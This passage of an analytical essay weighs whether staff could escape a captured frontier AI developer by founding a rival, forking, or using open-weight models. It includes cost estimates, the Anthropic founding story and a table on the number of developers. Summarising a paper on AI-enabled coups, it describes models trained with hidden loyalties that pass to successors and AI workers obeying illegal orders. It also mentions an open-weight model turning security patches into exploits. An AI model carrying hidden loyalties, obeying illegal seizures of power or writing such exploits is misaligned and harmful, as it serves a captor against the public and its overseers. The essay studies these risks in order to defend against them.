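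People who had worked at a leading developer would know which experiments had failed and could skip many of them. Suppose they spend $4 billion on experiments instead of $18 billion, and employ 500 people at $1 million a year each.

| Stage | Months | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire people and rent chips | 6 | Little | $0.25 billion |
| Run experiments, write code, gather data | 6 | $4 billion | $0.25 billion |
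| Train the final model | 3 | $2 billion | $0.13 billion |
| Test and finish it | 2 | Little | $0.08 billion |
| Total | 17 | $6 billion | $0.7 billion |

The three-month training time comes from an illustration in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The other durations, the number of staff and the $4 billion are guesses. The staff figure may well be too low, because Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing earlier models such as GPT-4. With the same $6 billion of computing, those shares would raise the total from $6.7 billion to between $8.5 billion and $12 billion.

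Building a data centre would add much more, since a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion before it opens. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic's suppliers have been able to borrow roughly $35 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings because Broadcom and Google conditionally support the payments. A group that had just quit would need a backer of similar size.

The frontier would also move while the group was working. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, or sevenfold over 17 months. The group might get a model close to the frontier on the day it left for $6 billion of computing, but matching the frontier on the day it finished would take more like $43 billion.

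Existing developers do better than this because they can adopt each advance as it appears. The best open-weight models, most of which come from companies with much less computing power than the leaders, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A new group would probably finish between four and 17 months behind.

One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that a follower might match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distillation works less well as the follower's model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation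 also requires access to the leader's answers, so a captured developer could prevent it by keeping its best model private.

### Leaving OpenAI without the weights

Anthropic is the best-known case of people leaving a frontier developer to start another. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left with at least nine colleagues, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. That May, it announced its first $124 million in funding and said its staff had worked on GPT-3 and on the "scaling laws" that predict how models improve with more computing (Anthropic (2021)).

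The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic took knowledge and working relationships, but not GPT-3's weights, so this was exit without a fork in Berg and Berg's sense. Dario Amodei later said in an interview that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to build one's own with people one trusted. Their departure fits the danger Hirschman described, because OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to complain about safety. Nobody has measured how much that changed OpenAI.

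Anthropic took more than two years to offer its model, Claude, to the public, in March 2023. By late 2026 it was one of the largest AI companies in the world. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and spending commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Anthropic's history is evidence that people who leave a lab can reach the frontier without copying anything, but it is weaker evidence that they could do it now. Anthropic first raised $124 million, in 2021. At its third-quarter rate, it spends that much on computing in just over a day. A new group could raise far more than Anthropic did in 2021, because investors have seen what happened to Anthropic, but it would also need far more.

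Anthropic's founders had to build an overseer as well as a model. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its board. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can check the company only as long as they tolerate it, which was also the weakness of OpenAI's board.

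### Open weights as a way out

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a working model on the first day without having to train one, and its developer cannot take it back, raise its price or change how it behaves. When a US government order led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. Such an order could not have disabled copies of an open-weight model that people were already running on their own machines.

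Users had plenty of open-weight models to choose from in 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and Chinese. OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because most people who use Claude, for example, do not go through it. Amazon's Ergo and French company Mistral's Large 4 are also open-weight, so people who distrust Chinese developers have alternatives.

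The four-month lag is short enough to make switching to open weights a serious option. Axios points out that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. Users of a captured supplier would usually be better off leaving, even for a model only as good as the best from four months earlier. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, open weights improve what every user can get elsewhere before anyone has a reason to leave.

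Open weights also help overseers. Testers need the developer's permission to examine a closed model before release, but anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results. A breakaway team could use such models to develop and demonstrate its methods, though it could not examine the closed models likely to worry it most.

### What a download does not provide

Running a model is much easier than training its successor. When the company behind Redis changed the software's licence, programmers copied the last free version and kept improving it with ordinary computers and their own time. People who download a model can adapt it, but they need the billions of dollars estimated above to make a much better one. If the developer stops publishing weights, their copy gradually becomes outdated.

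Developers sometimes change their minds about releasing open models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed. It then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu, a Chinese company, switched to opening its models after DeepSeek's success. So open weights protect users against a captor only while some well-funded developer still finds it worthwhile to give its models away.

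The lag also varies around its average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. Models that learn from another model's answers may do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use, so the practical gap could be longer still. SemiAnalysis, which studies the AI industry, thinks the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading developer makes an advance and narrowing as rivals work out how it was done. A captor would have the most freedom just after such an advance.

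Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that the same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model can block such requests or close the user's account, but nobody can do this once a model's weights are public.

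A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. It can only hope that defenders act before attackers do. Forking a blockchain, by contrast, leaves the old ledger in place for anyone who thinks the fork was a mistake. The people most eager to copy a model may also be those who found its original overseer too strict.

### Capture that comes to light too late

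Hive's founders left Steem within three weeks, while Bitcoin's users argued for two years before Bitcoin Cash split off. An escape from a captured AI developer would involve more stages, and all of them would have to finish before the harm:

time to notice + time to organise + time to rebuild < time until the harm.

If staff take six months to notice the capture and two more to organise, a model that takes 17 months to train would be ready after 25 months. Adapting an open-weight model in one month would give them a weaker model after nine. If the harm comes after a year, only the adapted model would be ready in time, and it would help only if a model several months behind the frontier is good enough to prevent the harm. Preparation could shorten the time needed to organise and to build the model, as it did for the CVE Foundation, but it would do little to help staff notice the capture sooner.

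Noticing a problem could be the slowest stage. Anyone could count the exchanges' votes on Steem. Outsiders can test a model that a company sells, but not one it keeps for its own staff, which they may not know exists. *Keeping up with the GPTs* raises the possibility that leading developers will reserve their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers. The American framework of June 2026 calls for access to a model up to 30 days before other partners get it, which could be long after the company has begun using it internally.

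Models used internally can also help build the next ones. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. If that works, a lead of a few months could grow much larger while outsiders still see only the released products.

Some harms would remain even after a perfectly organised fork. Ethereum's miners could return the stolen ether because ownership of ether is recorded in a ledger they keep. But no fork could undo a death or recall a virus that someone had built with an AI model's help. A fork is useful against such harms only if it prevents them.

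### When those in charge need fewer people

Exit restrains people in charge because they lose something when others leave. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end their dependence on other people. Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and some attempts have failed because too many refused. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

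The paper describes several ways this could happen. A president or chief executive could deploy AI workers that obey that person's orders, even illegal ones. Someone with access to training could give a model a hidden loyalty, which the model might pass on to its successors if it helped build them. Or a few people could keep sole access to abilities in hacking, weapons design or planning that nobody else could match.

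All of these would weaken forking. In Clark and colleagues' game, complaints fail once L drops below 1, no matter how good the citizen's alternative is. OpenAI's staff could overrule the board in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems did nine tenths of the company's work, losing 700 people might hurt it about as much as losing 70 would have in 2023. A hidden loyalty in the model would also defeat people who left with a copy, because their copy would still serve the captor.

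It is uncertain how close this is. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Their work is changing quickly, but a researcher who directs a hundred agents may be harder to replace than one who directs none. There is no comparable evidence that AI systems can replace an army or a police force. The plan would also fail if the AI systems did not reliably do what the plotters wanted.

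Plotters would still need chips and electricity. As they came to depend less on their staff, they would depend more on the companies that own the data centres, which could cut them off. A handful of firms would then hold the power of exit that thousands of employees hold now, and those firms would be easier to capture, particularly for a government that already regulates them.

Davidson and his co-authors propose remedies that would have to be in place beforehand. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful abilities. A body with its own access could at least see what a captor was able to do. These remedies depend on developers agreeing to them while they can still refuse.

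### Whether more developers would make things worse

A second developer limits what a captured one can do, but competition also gives both a reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly out of concern for safety. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) recounts that they kept Claude from the public because they feared starting a race, and that OpenAI started one anyway by releasing ChatGPT. According to Mowshowitz, by October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve AI, and it was not prepared to slow down alone.

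Their defenders can reply that the race would have happened without them, and that it is better to have cautious people near the front. The first claim is plausible, given what OpenAI did. But each additional developer is another that has to agree to a pause and keep to it.

Both risks depend on the number of developers, in opposite directions. Suppose each developer near the frontier has a 5% chance of breaking a pause and a 5% chance of being captured, independently of the others.

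| Developers near the frontier | At least one breaks the pause | All are captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost 0% |

On these numbers, the second developer provides nearly all the protection against a captor with no rivals, while each added developer raises the risk to the pause. The assumption of independence overstates the protection that larger groups provide. Developers rent from the same few cloud companies, and one government could put pressure on all the American ones at once, so five of them may offer little more protection than two. A captured developer might also be so far ahead that its honest rivals could not restrain it, in which case another strong competitor would add more protection than the table indicates.

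Each new developer adds to the danger if any single developer could cause a catastrophe by releasing a dangerous model, but reduces it if the catastrophe is a seizure of power that requires a monopoly on the best AI. At least five well-resourced developers are already at work, so another one founded by defectors would probably intensify the race more than it would protect against a monopoly, unless one of the existing developers had pulled well ahead.

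A new overseer is easier to justify, because testers do not have to train a frontier model or win customers. The $6.7 billion in the estimate would pay for the British institute for more than 80 years. An extra overseer would not speed up the race, but it could not enforce a pause by itself. The developers would have to stop voluntarily, or someone with power over their chips or markets would have to make them.
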